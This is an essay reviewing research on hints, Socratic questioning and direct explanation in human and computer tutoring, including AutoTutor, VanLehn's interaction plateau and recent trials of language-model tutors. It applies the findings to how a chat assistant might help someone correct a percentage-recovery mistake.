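Hints are hard to use without some knowledge of the subject. "Divide the amount you lost by the amount you have now" is little help to someone who doesn't see why that would give a percentage. In *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, Roll, Baker and colleagues followed 38 high-school students who used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor for two months. They compared what each student did on a step with how well that student did on later steps that needed the same skill. On steps where students had little skill, they tended to do better later when they had attempted an answer than when they had asked for a hint.

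The Help Tutor project had listed "Making an error is better than asking for a hint" among students' mistaken beliefs, but for a beginner it may be partly true. The finding is less of a problem for Sweller because the tutor immediately marked each attempt right or wrong, so these students were not searching for answers without help. It is also only an association, and students who keep trying may be more determined.

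A classroom experiment points to a different reason for giving beginners something to do. In *To Tutor or Not to Tutor*, Razzaq and Heffernan tested two kinds of help in ASSISTments, a mathematics system used in Massachusetts schools. When students got a problem wrong or asked for help, the software either took them through it in steps, with a question at each step and hints on request, or showed the whole solution. Each student used both methods for 20 minutes each, on different topics. Students worked much faster with the solutions, getting through about 17 problems on one topic, compared with 12 with the steps.

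Students who were better at mathematics learned more from the solutions, while weaker students learned slightly more from the steps. Cognitive load theory predicts the opposite, since novices should gain the most from a full solution. Razzaq and Heffernan suspect that weaker students struggled to concentrate on a written solution, and that having to respond at every step kept them working. People who skim an assistant's long explanations may have the same problem.

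The evidence for this pattern is thin, because across all the problems it could easily have arisen by chance ($p = 0.17$). Razzaq and Heffernan report a stronger result ($p = 0.006$) on the hardest question, which asked for a marathon runner's speed over 26 miles if she finished $x$ minutes faster than her usual 208 (the answer is $26/(208 - x)$ miles per minute). But the test statistic printed beside that result gives a $p$-value of about 0.5, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

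### Whether to wait for a request

If students often fail to ask for help, the software could show hints automatically. In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan tested this in ASSISTments with 72 students aged 12 to 14. Each student worked on one algebra topic with hints available on request and on another with a hint shown after every error. In both versions, hints came in a series of three to five, and the last one gave the answer. Students took the same four-question test before and after each topic.

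Scores rose by 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and by 4.1 points with automatic hints, a difference of 0.35 SD ($p = 0.04$). On a four-question test, these gains equal about half a question and a sixth of a question. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.74 SD, so the true advantage of hints on request could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite large.

Students who asked for many hints accounted for most of the difference. Razzaq and Heffernan think these students may have been good at judging when a hint would be useful, and that automatic hints distracted or annoyed them. Students who asked for few hints did about equally well either way, perhaps because some had been avoiding help and benefited when it appeared. Even among students who often went to the bottom-out hint, scores rose by 11 points with hints on request and not at all with automatic hints.

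An automatic hint after every error also leaves students no time to notice a slip themselves. Richard Burton and John Seely Brown, who built an early computer coach, warned in 1982 that tutors who interrupt too often may stop students from learning to detect their own errors. But the comparison between automatic hints and hints on request was not entirely fair to automatic hints, because it lasted one class period and the students had used hints on request all year. Charles Murray and Kurt VanLehn found in 2006 that unrequested help was more effective for some students and could save time when a student was floundering. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor's rule to step in after two wrong attempts is a compromise between the two approaches.

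An assistant cannot wait for the fund owner to ask for help, because someone who believes that a 20 per cent rise will undo the loss has no reason to ask. Students using ASSISTments did not have this problem, since the software flagged wrong answers whether or not it also gave a hint. An assistant can come closest to this by pointing out the error unasked and letting the user decide what comes next: "A 20 per cent rise won't quite get you back to where you started. Do you want a hint, or just the figure?"

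Hints in steps would suit someone practising percentages. For someone about to make a financial decision, they add another message before the number that person needs. Misuse is also easier than in a tutoring system, because the user can skip every hint by typing "just the figure". If they then read the explanation, they have done much the same as the better students in Shih and colleagues' study. Someone who only wanted the number would probably not have learned much from the hints either.

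## The case for Socratic questioning

Socratic questioning, unlike a series of hints, only works if the person replies. Its supporters think that someone who finds an error themselves understands it better than someone who has been corrected, and is less likely to repeat it.

The classic example is in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks a boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long, and the boy says to double the sides. Socrates gets him to work out that the new square would cover sixteen square feet rather than eight. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. More questions lead him to draw the new square on the diagonal of the old one, so each side is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long.

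### Rules for a Socratic tutor

Collins and Stevens (1981), in *A Cognitive Theory of Interactive Teaching*, tried to work out the rules that such teachers follow. They analysed the *Meno* along with transcripts of modern lessons in subjects including arithmetic, geography, law and moral education. The teachers often tried to bring out a student's wrong ideas so that the student would not make the same mistakes later.

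Much of the skill in Socratic questioning is choosing cases. Suppose a student says that rice grows where it rains a lot. The teacher can show that heavy rain isn't necessary by asking about a dry place where farmers irrigate rice from a river, or that it isn't sufficient by asking about a wet place that is too cold for rice. These counterexamples correct different mistakes, so the teacher has to know which one the student is making.

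Teachers also vary cases systematically so that a pattern stands out. Richard Anderson, one of the teachers in the transcripts, set problems such as 7 × 4 + 3 × 4 and changed the numbers until the student noticed the shortcut of adding 7 and 3 first. In a third technique, the teacher traces the consequences of a student's idea until they contradict something the student accepts, as Socrates did with the sixteen square feet.

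*Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) quotes an example from Collins's work. A student thinks the Cascade Mountains have no effect on rainfall in Oregon. The tutor asks how the Andes can affect rainfall in the Amazon if the Cascades don't affect it in Oregon. The student has to change their mind about the Cascades or find a relevant difference between the two ranges.

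Programmers tried early on to make computers do this. Jaime Carbonell's 1970 program SCHOLAR discussed geography with students in typed English. Stevens and Collins followed it with WHY, a program about the causes of rainfall, described in their 1977 paper *The Goal Structure of a Socratic Tutor*. WHY's teaching strategies were if-then rules for presenting cases, asking for predictions and entrapping students who had a wrong idea. In Stevens, Collins and Goldin's *Diagnosing Students' Misconceptions in Causal Models*, the tutor "debugs" a student's knowledge much as a programmer debugs code. To do this, the tutor must diagnose the misconception, which is hard to do from a few typed words.

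Collins and Stevens chose teachers who already used these methods, so their transcripts show how to question people but not whether questioning teaches more than explaining.

### Questioning the fund owner

An assistant using these techniques would look for a case where the fund owner's rule obviously fails. It might ask, "Suppose the fund had fallen 100 per cent. Would a 100 per cent rise bring it back?" The owner can see without arithmetic that a fund worth nothing is still worth nothing after it doubles.

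They might reply that a total loss is a special case. The assistant could then ask about a fund that falls by half and then rises by half. Such a fund goes from 100 to 50, then only to 75. Asking "So what is the rise a percentage of?" may then be enough for the owner to see that their own 20 per cent rise would apply to 80. Finally, the assistant could ask, "What share of the 80 do you need to gain?" The answer is 25 per cent.

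The exchange takes at least three questions to reach a number the assistant could have given at once. An owner who leaves after the second question knows not to trust the old figure but has nothing to replace it, because counterexamples show that a rule is wrong without supplying the right one.

### How AutoTutor works

AutoTutor, which researchers at the University of Memphis began building in 1997, is the best-known conversational tutoring system. It has taught subjects including computer literacy, physics and critical thinking. *AutoTutor and Family* (Nye, Graesser and Hu, 2014) describes how it works and what came from it.

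Each conversation starts with a question that needs an explanation, such as what happens to a boy's keys if he lets go of them in a free-falling elevator. The lesson's author has already written two to ten "expectations", the points a full answer should contain, and listed up to five common misconceptions. One expectation might be that the keys and the elevator have the same acceleration.

When the student types an answer, the software compares it with every item on both lists. Early versions relied on latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, based on which words tend to appear in the same documents. The similarity of two texts with vectors $a$ and $b$ is then

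$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The similarity score is close to 1 for texts on the same subject and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the answer is similar enough to an expectation, the software counts that point as covered.

The method ignores word order, so it would give "The rise is on the smaller amount and the fall on the larger" the same vector as "The fall is on the smaller amount and the rise on the larger", although only the first is true of the fund. Current language models can easily distinguish the two sentences.

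For each point the student has not covered, AutoTutor goes through up to four moves, stopping as soon as the student makes the point. The table shows an example of each move from the physics tutor, with a version for the fund.

| Move | What it does | Physics tutor | Fund owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Asks for more, without saying what | "Anything else?" | "Can you say more about why?" |
| Hint | Directs attention to the missing idea | "What do you think about the gravitational force on this object?" | "What would the rise be a percentage of?" |
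| Prompt | Asks for one missing word or phrase | "The force on the objects from gravity acts in which direction?" | "So the rise applies to an amount that is larger or smaller than before?" |
| Assertion | States the point | "The force of gravity on both objects is equal." | "The rise applies to the smaller amount that's left." |

A student who knows the subject may need only a nudge to say more, such as "What else?", while a weaker one may need the tutor to state the point. If a complete answer to a physics question has many points, covering them all can take 30 to 100 turns.

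The cycle therefore ends with AutoTutor telling the student the answer, as a series of graded hints does. If a student's answer matches a misconception, the software can also correct it right away, with a reply such as "No, the force of gravity on both objects is equal." It mostly uses questions to help students complete a partly correct explanation, not to lead them to a contradiction. Nye and colleagues say this is partly because even experts find it hard to predict what students will get wrong.

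One version of AutoTutor moved on once it had stated a point. The next version kept going until the student had stated the point too, but the two performed about equally well. If students learned mainly by putting ideas into words, the second version should have done better. The designers also tried going through the hints, prompts and assertions twice, but stopped because it frustrated students.

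### Why questions might teach

Self-explanation is the mechanism with the most direct evidence. Explaining a sentence to yourself requires connecting it to what you already know, and you may notice a gap you would otherwise have read past. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) summarises a 1994 experiment in which pupils read about the human circulatory system. An experimenter prompted 14 of them to explain each sentence, with questions such as "What else does it mean to you?" Another ten read the text twice. The prompted pupils scored 0.37 SD higher, and the gap was wider on the harder questions. The prompts contained no biology, so the pupils' own explanations probably produced the gain. But the experiment compared explaining only with rereading, so it doesn't show whether explaining works better than hearing a good explanation.

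Questions may also help through retrieval. People tend to remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it, and a question makes them recall it. Graesser and colleagues found that students often know more than they say at first. When a student gave a vague answer and the tutor only encouraged them to go on, the student's next contribution was completely correct 26 per cent of the time. This shows that those students already had the knowledge, but not that recalling it helped them remember it later. Retrieval also can't help a fund owner who has never noticed that the rise applies to a different amount, because they have nothing to recall.

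The third proposed mechanism is specific to Socratic questioning, which can lead people to see their own rule fail. Someone who is told "25 per cent" can accept the figure and keep the faulty rule that produced 20. Seeing that the rule turns zero into zero gives them a reason to drop it, although the contradiction may also leave them confused. Chi and colleagues cite a study of two physics tutors in which students were more likely to learn a rule if they had made an error and recognised it. The study found no such association between the tutors' explanations and learning.

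I think this is better evidence for pointing out errors than for withholding the correction, since a student can recognise an error either because a question exposed it or because the tutor said "that's wrong".

### Socratic against didactic tutoring

*A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring* (Rosé, Moore and colleagues, 2001) is the most direct early comparison of questioning with explaining. Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh with little or no background in electronics took a short computer-based course on basic electricity. The researchers randomly assigned them to Socratic or didactic tutoring. The same human tutor taught both groups by typed messages, usually stepping in when a student made a mistake.

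In one exercise, students had to find places in a circuit where a meter would show a voltage, and many tried to measure across a closed switch. In the didactic style, the tutor explained that the meter needs a difference in charge between its two leads, then asked where the student could put them. In the Socratic style, the tutor asked whether the switch was a source of electricity. The student said it was. The tutor's next questions led the student to see that the switch neither supplies nor uses energy, and so has no voltage across it.

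The researchers used a 40-question test to score each student's mastery of 47 rules about electricity. The Socratic group's average total rose from 10.4 to 27.5, and the didactic group's from 14.3 to 25.5. The difference between these gains is about 1 SD, which would be very large if it were reliable. But with so few students, a difference this large would appear by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

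By chance, the Socratic students had also averaged higher on the SAT, the American university entrance test, with 1161 against 961 for the didactic students. When the researchers adjusted for SAT scores, which they had for only 17 students, the remaining difference was not statistically significant ($p > 0.20$).

Rosé and colleagues also point out that, on each of the 47 rules, more students improved in the Socratic group than in the didactic group, and calculate that this would almost never happen by chance. This calculation overstates the evidence, because the same 20 people supplied all 47 comparisons. If one group happened to contain better students, it would tend to lead on most of the rules.

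The trial doesn't test the method of the *Meno* either. The Socratic tutor rarely used proof by contradiction, and the didactic tutor also asked questions, though only about 70 per cent as many open-ended ones. The main difference was whether the tutor explained before asking. Johanna Moore, one of the researchers, later helped reanalyse the dialogues. That reanalysis, Core, Moore and Zinn's *The Role of Initiative in Tutorial Dialogue*, says the dialogues allow no firm conclusion about how effective Socratic tutoring is.

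### When tutors stopped explaining

Chi and colleagues changed the tutors' behaviour far more. They recruited 11 nursing and biology students who had never tutored, and had each teach one 13- or 14-year-old about the circulatory system. Each pair went through an 86-sentence text together, and the tutors could teach however they liked. A week later the same tutors taught 11 new pupils. This time the researchers told them not to explain or give feedback, but to prompt the pupils with questions such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?"

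| Average per session | Free to explain | Told to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by the tutor | 621 | 178 |
| Explanations by the tutor | 327 | 7 |
| Statements by the pupil | 206 | 375 |
| Score on facts stated in the text | 64% | 65% |
| Score on questions that combined several sentences | 45% | 46% |
| Score on harder inferences | 35% | 33% |
| Score on questions about health | 31% | 41% |

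The tutors almost stopped explaining and the pupils talked nearly twice as much, but none of the differences in test scores was statistically significant. The sessions took the same time, about 1.8 hours.

This result can support either side. Those who favour questioning can say that more than 300 explanations per session added nothing that pupils could not work out with some prompting, while those who favour telling can say that nearly doubling the pupils' talk added nothing either. The experiment can't settle this because, with groups of 11, it could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 1.2 SD. The researchers also did not assign pupils to the two conditions at random, and the tutors had some practice by the second week.

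Another problem was that nine tutors happened to give away answers to test questions while explaining, which favoured the pupils who heard explanations. On those questions, these tutors' pupils earned 75 per cent of the available points, compared with 44 per cent for the pupils the same tutors later prompted. Since overall scores were similar, the prompted pupils must have done better on the other questions. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that working things out may teach more than listening. The 75 per cent score also shows that pupils usually remembered the specific things a tutor told them, at least until the test.

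The prompted pupils could also learn from the text in front of them. They read from it far more often than the other pupils, and how much they learned correlated strongly with their reading ability (0.65 to 0.86). When tutors explained, reading ability made no clear difference. Prompting may therefore work best for people who can learn from the material by themselves. A fund owner using a chat assistant has no textbook open, so an assistant that only prompts removes the main source of help.

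### Why talk and learning go together

Studies of tutoring often find that students who talk more learn more. Core and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a student's share of the words in the electricity dialogues and how much the student learned. This suggests that a tutor should get students to talk, although a correlation doesn't show that talking caused the learning.

But VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2005), in *When is Reading Just as Effective as One-on-One Interactive Human Tutoring?*, point out that a third factor, such as interest or diligence, could increase both talking and learning. A student who finds circuits interesting will probably say more about them and also study harder. Ability could have the same effect. In the electricity dialogues, the Socratic students said more and also had higher SAT scores, so part of the correlation may reflect who was in each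 group. Learning can also cause talking, because a student who has begun to understand has more to say.

Chi and colleagues' experiment is a better test, because the researchers caused the extra talk. The prompted pupils did not learn more than the other pupils, though they should have if each additional statement taught as much as the correlation suggests. Within the prompted group, the pupils who talked most did not learn more either.

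In their first set of sessions, pupils who commented on their own understanding without being asked, for instance by saying that something made no sense, learned much more (correlations of about 0.8 on the harder questions). When the tutor prompted similar comments by asking "Are you following?", the comments were unrelated to learning. Pupils who notice gaps in their understanding are probably already thinking carefully, and asking other pupils about gaps doesn't make them think that way.

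What people say in reply may matter more than how much they say in total. In *The Role of Why Questions in Effective Human Tutoring*, Rosé, Bhembe and colleagues studied seven students who discussed physics with an expert tutor. Students with a longer average answer learned more, but the total number of words they typed made no clear difference. Answers to open-ended questions were about 22 words long, compared with 12 for other questions, and seemed more likely to contain a mistake. The researchers suggest that open-ended questions help because a mistake gives the tutor something to correct. A study of seven students can't establish this, but if it is right, questioning works partly by showing the tutor what to tell the student.

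### What human tutors do

Ordinary tutors hardly ever use the Socratic method. Graesser and colleagues analysed 66 recorded sessions with 13 tutors, who were either graduate students teaching research methods to undergraduates or high-school students teaching algebra to younger pupils. The tutors asked about 100 questions an hour, but Socratic questioning was "virtually non-existent".

Tutors usually deal with errors indirectly. When students in these sessions said something wrong, the tutors slipped in a correct answer 38 per cent of the time, began a longer explanation 25 per cent of the time, gave hints 28 per cent and asked a leading question 19 per cent (some replies did more than one of these). They also responded to errors with brief praise or agreement more often than with criticism. One tutor pointed to a bar graph and asked what it was called. The student said "a histogram", which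 is a different kind of chart, and the tutor answered, "Allright, or a bar graph." The student may never have noticed the correction. An assistant that told the fund owner "Right, so about 25 per cent" would make the same mistake.

The tutors had little or no training, so the absence of Socratic questioning may only show that it is difficult. But experienced tutors explain a lot too. Nye and colleagues describe a study of 50 hours of teaching by a dozen tutors with teaching licences, excellent references and at least five years' experience. These tutors used 30 per cent of their turns for short lectures and 46 per cent to help students work through a question or problem. They usually explained first and then helped the student apply the explanation, which is close to what Clark and colleagues recommend.

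Ordinary tutors could still use questions better to find out what a student knows. In 92 per cent of cases, Graesser and colleagues' tutors checked understanding by simply asking whether the student understood. The replies were almost useless, and the better students were more likely to say no. One pupil said he had no trouble with word problems, but could not write an equation for the first one the tutor gave him. After explaining the fund owner's mistake, an assistant would learn more by asking how much a fund must gain to recover from a 40 per cent fall than by asking "Does that make sense?" An owner who has understood will answer "about 67 per cent" rather than the "40 per cent" that the old rule gives.

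## Whether questioning teaches more than telling

Studies by Rosé and colleagues and by Chi and colleagues found no reliable difference in learning between students whose tutors questioned them and students whose tutors explained more, but the groups were too small to rule one out. In many other comparisons, tutored students may get explanations that students reading a textbook don't. For example, a tutor can explain what a chamber of the heart is to a student who asks, while a textbook may use the term without defining it. If the tutored student then does better on a test, the reason may be this extra telling rather than the questioning.

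A fair test therefore has to give all students the same content. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues tried to do this in seven experiments on learning physics, reported in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (2007).

### Dialogue against text with the same content

In earlier studies, students usually learned more from dialogue than from reading a text or watching a lecture. When the comparison group also had problems to solve or questions to answer, both groups usually learned about the same amount. For example, two computer tutors taught students to predict how the heart and circulation respond to medical events. When a student made a wrong prediction, one tutor printed an explanation and the other began a typed conversation. Students learned about as much from either.

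VanLehn and colleagues asked students questions such as whether a light car or a heavy truck feels the greater force in a head-on collision, and which one's motion changes more. The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it has less mass. In most of the experiments, every student typed an answer, got help with its flaws and then read a model answer. The groups differed only in the kind of help they got. Some students discussed their answer with a physics teacher, some with one of two computer tutors (Why2-Atlas or a physics version of AutoTutor), and the rest read short written lessons.

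The researchers wrote the lessons by turning Why2-Atlas's dialogues into statements. For example, a question about which way gravity pulls on a pumpkin became a statement that gravity pulls it downwards. Readers got every lesson, including those on mistakes they had not made.

The table shows average scores on a multiple-choice posttest, adjusted for pretest scores. The tests differed between some rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

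| Students | Who the material was for | Dialogue | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had studied college physics | Students like them | 76–78% | 79% |
| Had studied college physics (shorter course) | Students like them | 72% | 66% |
| Novices | Physics students | 74% spoken, 66% typed | 57% |
| Novices (shorter course) | Physics students | 63–67% | 60% |
| Novices | Novices | 47–50% | 49% |

Dialogue was reliably better overall than the written lessons only for novices who took the full course meant for physics students. Their advantage was 0.80 SD when they typed to a human tutor and 1.64 SD when they spoke to one. In the shorter version of that course, human tutors did better than the lessons only with students who had the lowest pretest scores, and those groups had just 9 and 11 people.

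VanLehn and colleagues explain the pattern with the "zone of proximal development", a term from developmental psychology for the tasks a person can manage with help but not alone. Students who could follow the lessons by themselves gained nothing from a tutor, but novices needed one when the material was above their level.

It is less clear how the tutors helped those novices. To follow the lessons, for example, readers had to know how to analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately. A tutor who saw that a student didn't know this could explain it, so the clearest advantage for dialogue may come partly from telling students what they don't know. Two other explanations are that readers skipped parts they found hard, which is difficult to do in conversation, and that tutored students learned from having their wrong answers corrected. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The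 tutored students who finished may also have been more determined, because 8 of the 42 novices who started with a tutor dropped out and none of the 20 readers did, although the dropouts had scored the same on the pretest.

Dialogue may still help prepared students, despite the ties. The first experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 1 SD but could easily have missed one of 0.3. In the shorter course for physics students, those who used AutoTutor scored 6 percentage points (roughly 0.4 SD) higher than the readers, and they had the same lead a week later. Neither result was statistically reliable ($p = 0.10$ and $p = 0.14$), but an advantage of that size would matter if it were real.

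The kind of text made a large difference. In one experiment, students who read passages from an ordinary textbook on the same topics, without writing answers, scored no better than students who got no instruction and 1.02 SD below students who used AutoTutor. VanLehn and colleagues first suspected that writing answers had made the readers in the other experiments pay more attention. But novices who later read good lessons without writing anything did as well as everyone else (53 per cent on the test in the table's last row). The textbook probably failed mainly because it introduced concepts in general terms, while students had to apply them to particular problems on the test.

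### Why more interaction stops helping

The ties surprised the researchers, who, like many people in the field, had assumed that human tutors would teach more than text. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, calls this expectation the interaction granularity hypothesis, which predicts that students learn more as the tutor responds to smaller pieces of their work.

VanLehn tested the hypothesis in a 2011 review of tutoring experiments. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, lists the results:

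| Kind of tutoring | What the tutor responds to | Average advantage over no tutoring | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | The final answer | 0.31 SD | 165 |
| Step-based | Each step towards the answer | 0.76 SD | 28 |
| Substep-based | The reasoning behind a step | 0.40 SD | 26 |
| Human | Anything the student says or does | 0.79 SD | 10 |

Why2-Atlas and AutoTutor are substep-based because they ask students about the reasoning behind a step. The figure of 0.40 SD is weak evidence that such questions do harm, since the rows come from different experiments, with different subjects and tests. Experiments that compared two kinds of tutoring directly are a better guide. In 11 of these, substep-based tutors did better than step-based ones by an average of 0.16 SD, but no single difference was reliable. Human tutors did better than step-based software by 0.21 SD in ten comparisons,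 and three of those differences were reliable.

VanLehn concluded that learning increases as tutors move from final answers to steps and then levels off, and called this the interaction plateau. An average of 0.16 SD could still be a small but real benefit, because small experiments would usually miss an effect of that size.

LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* offers a reason for the levelling off. Good designers place the steps close enough together that most students can eventually get from one to the next by themselves, so a tutor who asks about the reasoning between steps is helping with something the student would have managed anyway. For example, someone who can do each of the three steps in the fund problem has little left to discuss. LearnLab also counts the written physics lessons as step-based, because students read them after attempting an answer. By that definition, telling students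 the correct step after an attempt is enough to reach the plateau.

Chi, Jordan and VanLehn suggest another reason, which is that the tutors in these experiments were bad at choosing what to ask or say within a step. If so, a better questioner might go beyond the plateau. Some of the research in VanLehn's review of human tutors fits this. Tutors rarely ask questions that would reveal a specific misconception. When researchers gave them a detailed diagnosis of a student's misconceptions, they typically taught the same way and no more effectively. They did improve when researchers told them which correct ideas the student had not yet learned. Asking questions to uncover a misconception mostly takes time if the tutor doesn't use what the answers reveal.

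All these averages also depend on the test. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, analysed 50 evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. But the gain depended heavily on whether researchers used a locally developed test or a standardised one. A local test can closely match what the software taught. Someone who has practised recovering from losses of 10 and 20 per cent will do well on a question about a 40 per cent loss, but a general test of financial knowledge might not include one. This is a reason to expect a gain much smaller than 0.7 SD from an assistant whose users face problems nobody chose in advance.

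### A Socratic tutor built on a language model

The computer tutors in VanLehn and colleagues' experiments often failed to recognise a correct statement and made the student repeat it. Current language models interpret typed answers far more accurately, so the earlier findings that questioning and telling taught equally well may not apply to them.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested this with 400 adults in the United States. They chose people who could not write an equation for a fence around three sides of a rectangular field, with a river along the fourth. Participants then attempted three related problems, about a fence with a gate, a field with internal dividers, and a pen built from two materials with different prices. After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback, to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

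- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a diagram and a general explanation, written in advance
- the same diagram and explanation, plus two or three sentences by Gemini 3.5 Flash about the participant's own error
- a conversation with the same model, which had the correct equation but used questions to lead the participant to it

The Socratic tutor gave the answer if a participant had not found it after six replies. In one problem, 500 feet of fencing enclosed a rectangle except for a 10-foot gate in a side of length $x$. A participant wrote $x + 2y = 500$. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered $2x + 2y$. When the tutor asked about the gate, the participant again removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just ten feet of it, and the participant wrote $2x + 2y - 10 = 500$.

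Participants corrected 64 per cent of their errors this way (131 of 206). Everyone then took a test without help.

| | Correct answer | General explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of the practised problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Problem like the one before practice | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Problem combining several features | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
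| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the two explanation groups combined. The evidence is borderline ($p = 0.048$), and the advantage depends partly on the weak result for personalised explanations. The Socratic group was only 6 points ahead of the general-explanation group, a gap that could easily arise by chance with groups of 100. On the other two kinds of problem, the Socratic group had no reliable advantage over any other group.

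Before the experiment, Asher and colleagues predicted that questioning would teach no more than explaining and would feel more burdensome. Both predictions were wrong. The Socratic group reported less frustration than the explanation groups (by 0.39 SD) and more interest in the session (by 0.38 SD), even though practice took them nearly twice as long.

Neither the general explanation nor the personal one reliably improved scores over the bare equation, although people who got more than the equation rated their feedback as more effective. People who also got an explanation of their own mistake did no better than those who read only the general one, though many developers would expect such personal explanations to be a language model's main advantage. Asher and colleagues point out that the personal explanation may have been redundant or just more to read, because it came on top of the general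 one.

The experiment doesn't show that the questions themselves produced the gain. Only the Socratic group got to try a problem again after a mistake. They also received encouragement and had the problem broken into smaller parts. An explanation followed by a chance to try again might have worked as well. Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their errors scored higher on the test, but more able people would probably do both.

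### What the extra time buys

In VanLehn and colleagues' first experiment, students spent 61 minutes on the written lessons, 120 with human tutors and 160 to 183 with the computer tutors. (The human tutors also typed slowly, so their students waited another two and a half hours for replies.) Dividing the rise in average test scores by the time students spent working gives a rough rate of learning:

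$$\text{points per hour} = \frac{\text{test score} - \text{pretest score}}{\text{hours of work}}$$

Readers gained about 14 percentage points an hour, students with human tutors 7, and students with the computer tutors about 4.

For novices with material above their level, the rates are much closer. Including the half-hour they spent on an introductory text, they gained about 9 points an hour in spoken tutoring, 7 from the written lessons and 5 in typed tutoring, even with waiting time excluded. Typed tutoring, the format most like a chat with an assistant, taught these novices more in total than the lessons did but less per hour.

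These rates can mislead because people learn more slowly the longer they study. Someone who can't follow a text may also learn nothing from a second hour with it, and would then be right to choose the slower method.

In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the Socratic tutor took about six minutes longer than the explanations and raised scores on the practised skills by 9 points. People in the explanation groups spent a little over two minutes on each problem, so they could have done two or three more in those six extra minutes, but nobody knows whether that would have helped them more. Asher and colleagues predict that with equal time, questioning would still be better for people with many gaps in their knowledge, and that simpler feedback may be more efficient for people who can solve the problems alone.

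### Two trials in real courses

Volunteers in a laboratory nearly always do what researchers ask, while students in a classroom often stop paying attention. If questions help mainly by keeping people's attention, laboratory experiments will underestimate how much they help in classrooms.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a classroom trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Eedi runs a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, some read a hint written in advance for that mistake. Others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM, which had instructions to use Socratic questions. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM and could edit it before the student saw it.

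After reading a hint, 65 per cent of students got the same question right on a second try, compared with 91 per cent after a chat with a human tutor and 93 per cent after a chat with LearnLM. These figures are weak evidence of learning, because a student who has just discussed a question may know which option to pick without understanding why. The first question of the next unit is a better test, and students answered it correctly 56 per cent of the time after a hint, 61 per cent after human tutoring and 66 per cent after LearnLM.

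The 10-point difference between LearnLM and the hints is about 0.2 SD, close to Asher and colleagues' result, and the researchers were more than 99.9 per cent sure that LearnLM was better. They were 93.6 per cent sure that it was better than human tutors alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. But a chat gives a student more information than a single hint and presumably takes longer, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions. The comparison with human tutors comes closer to isolating it, since several tutors said LearnLM asked questions they would not have thought of. One said that before the trial she had mainly tried to identify a student's misconception herself, whereas LearnLM's drafts asked students what had made them choose their answer.

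The human tutors also kept LearnLM from asking students too many questions. They approved about three-quarters of its messages with little or no change, but 44 per cent of their edits adjusted the pace so students would not get exasperated. LearnLM tended to keep asking about a problem after the student had solved it. One tutor described a typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The trial therefore supports Socratic questioning with an experienced adult deciding when to stop, whereas an assistant would have to decide alone.

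*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tutors over three lab sessions of a graduate robotics course in Switzerland. One tutor answered students' requests with questions. The other gave direct help, but only after the student had written a clear request that showed some thought. Otherwise, it suggested two better versions of the request, and students often just pasted one in.

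The researchers analysed data from 66 students. In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks than the other group. Neither group learned reliably more than the other in the first two sessions, but in the third, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 SD more ($p = 0.01$).

The Socratic group started the third session 0.52 SD behind and finished only 0.20 SD ahead, so chance could account for much of that gain. A group that scores unusually low on one test tends to score closer to average on the next, whatever happens in between.

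During a later three-week project, 52 students from the two groups chose to use an ordinary chatbot without either tutor's restrictions. Thirteen of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor mainly asked the chatbot for explanations, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group ($p = 0.017$ for the overall difference in how the groups used it). Project groups with more students who mainly asked for explanations did better in an oral exam than groups with more who mainly asked for help with bugs. Brender and colleagues think the Socratic tutor taught students a better way to use AI. But the two groups had made similar requests while using the tutors, and only volunteers were in the later comparison. The Socratic group also rated its tutor as less helpful for learning, the opposite of what Asher and colleagues found.

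### Who gains from being questioned

Questions are most useful to people who can't follow an explanation without help but can answer smaller questions about it. For everyone else, questions take longer and have at most a small advantage over a well-matched explanation. VanLehn suggests that reading or listening may be better than dialogue when someone first meets an idea, simply because it is faster. Human tutors usually respond to an error by teaching the correct idea again, and this seems to be enough for most students.

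Most adults can follow a worked example with four numbers in it, so an assistant should start by giving the fund owner one.

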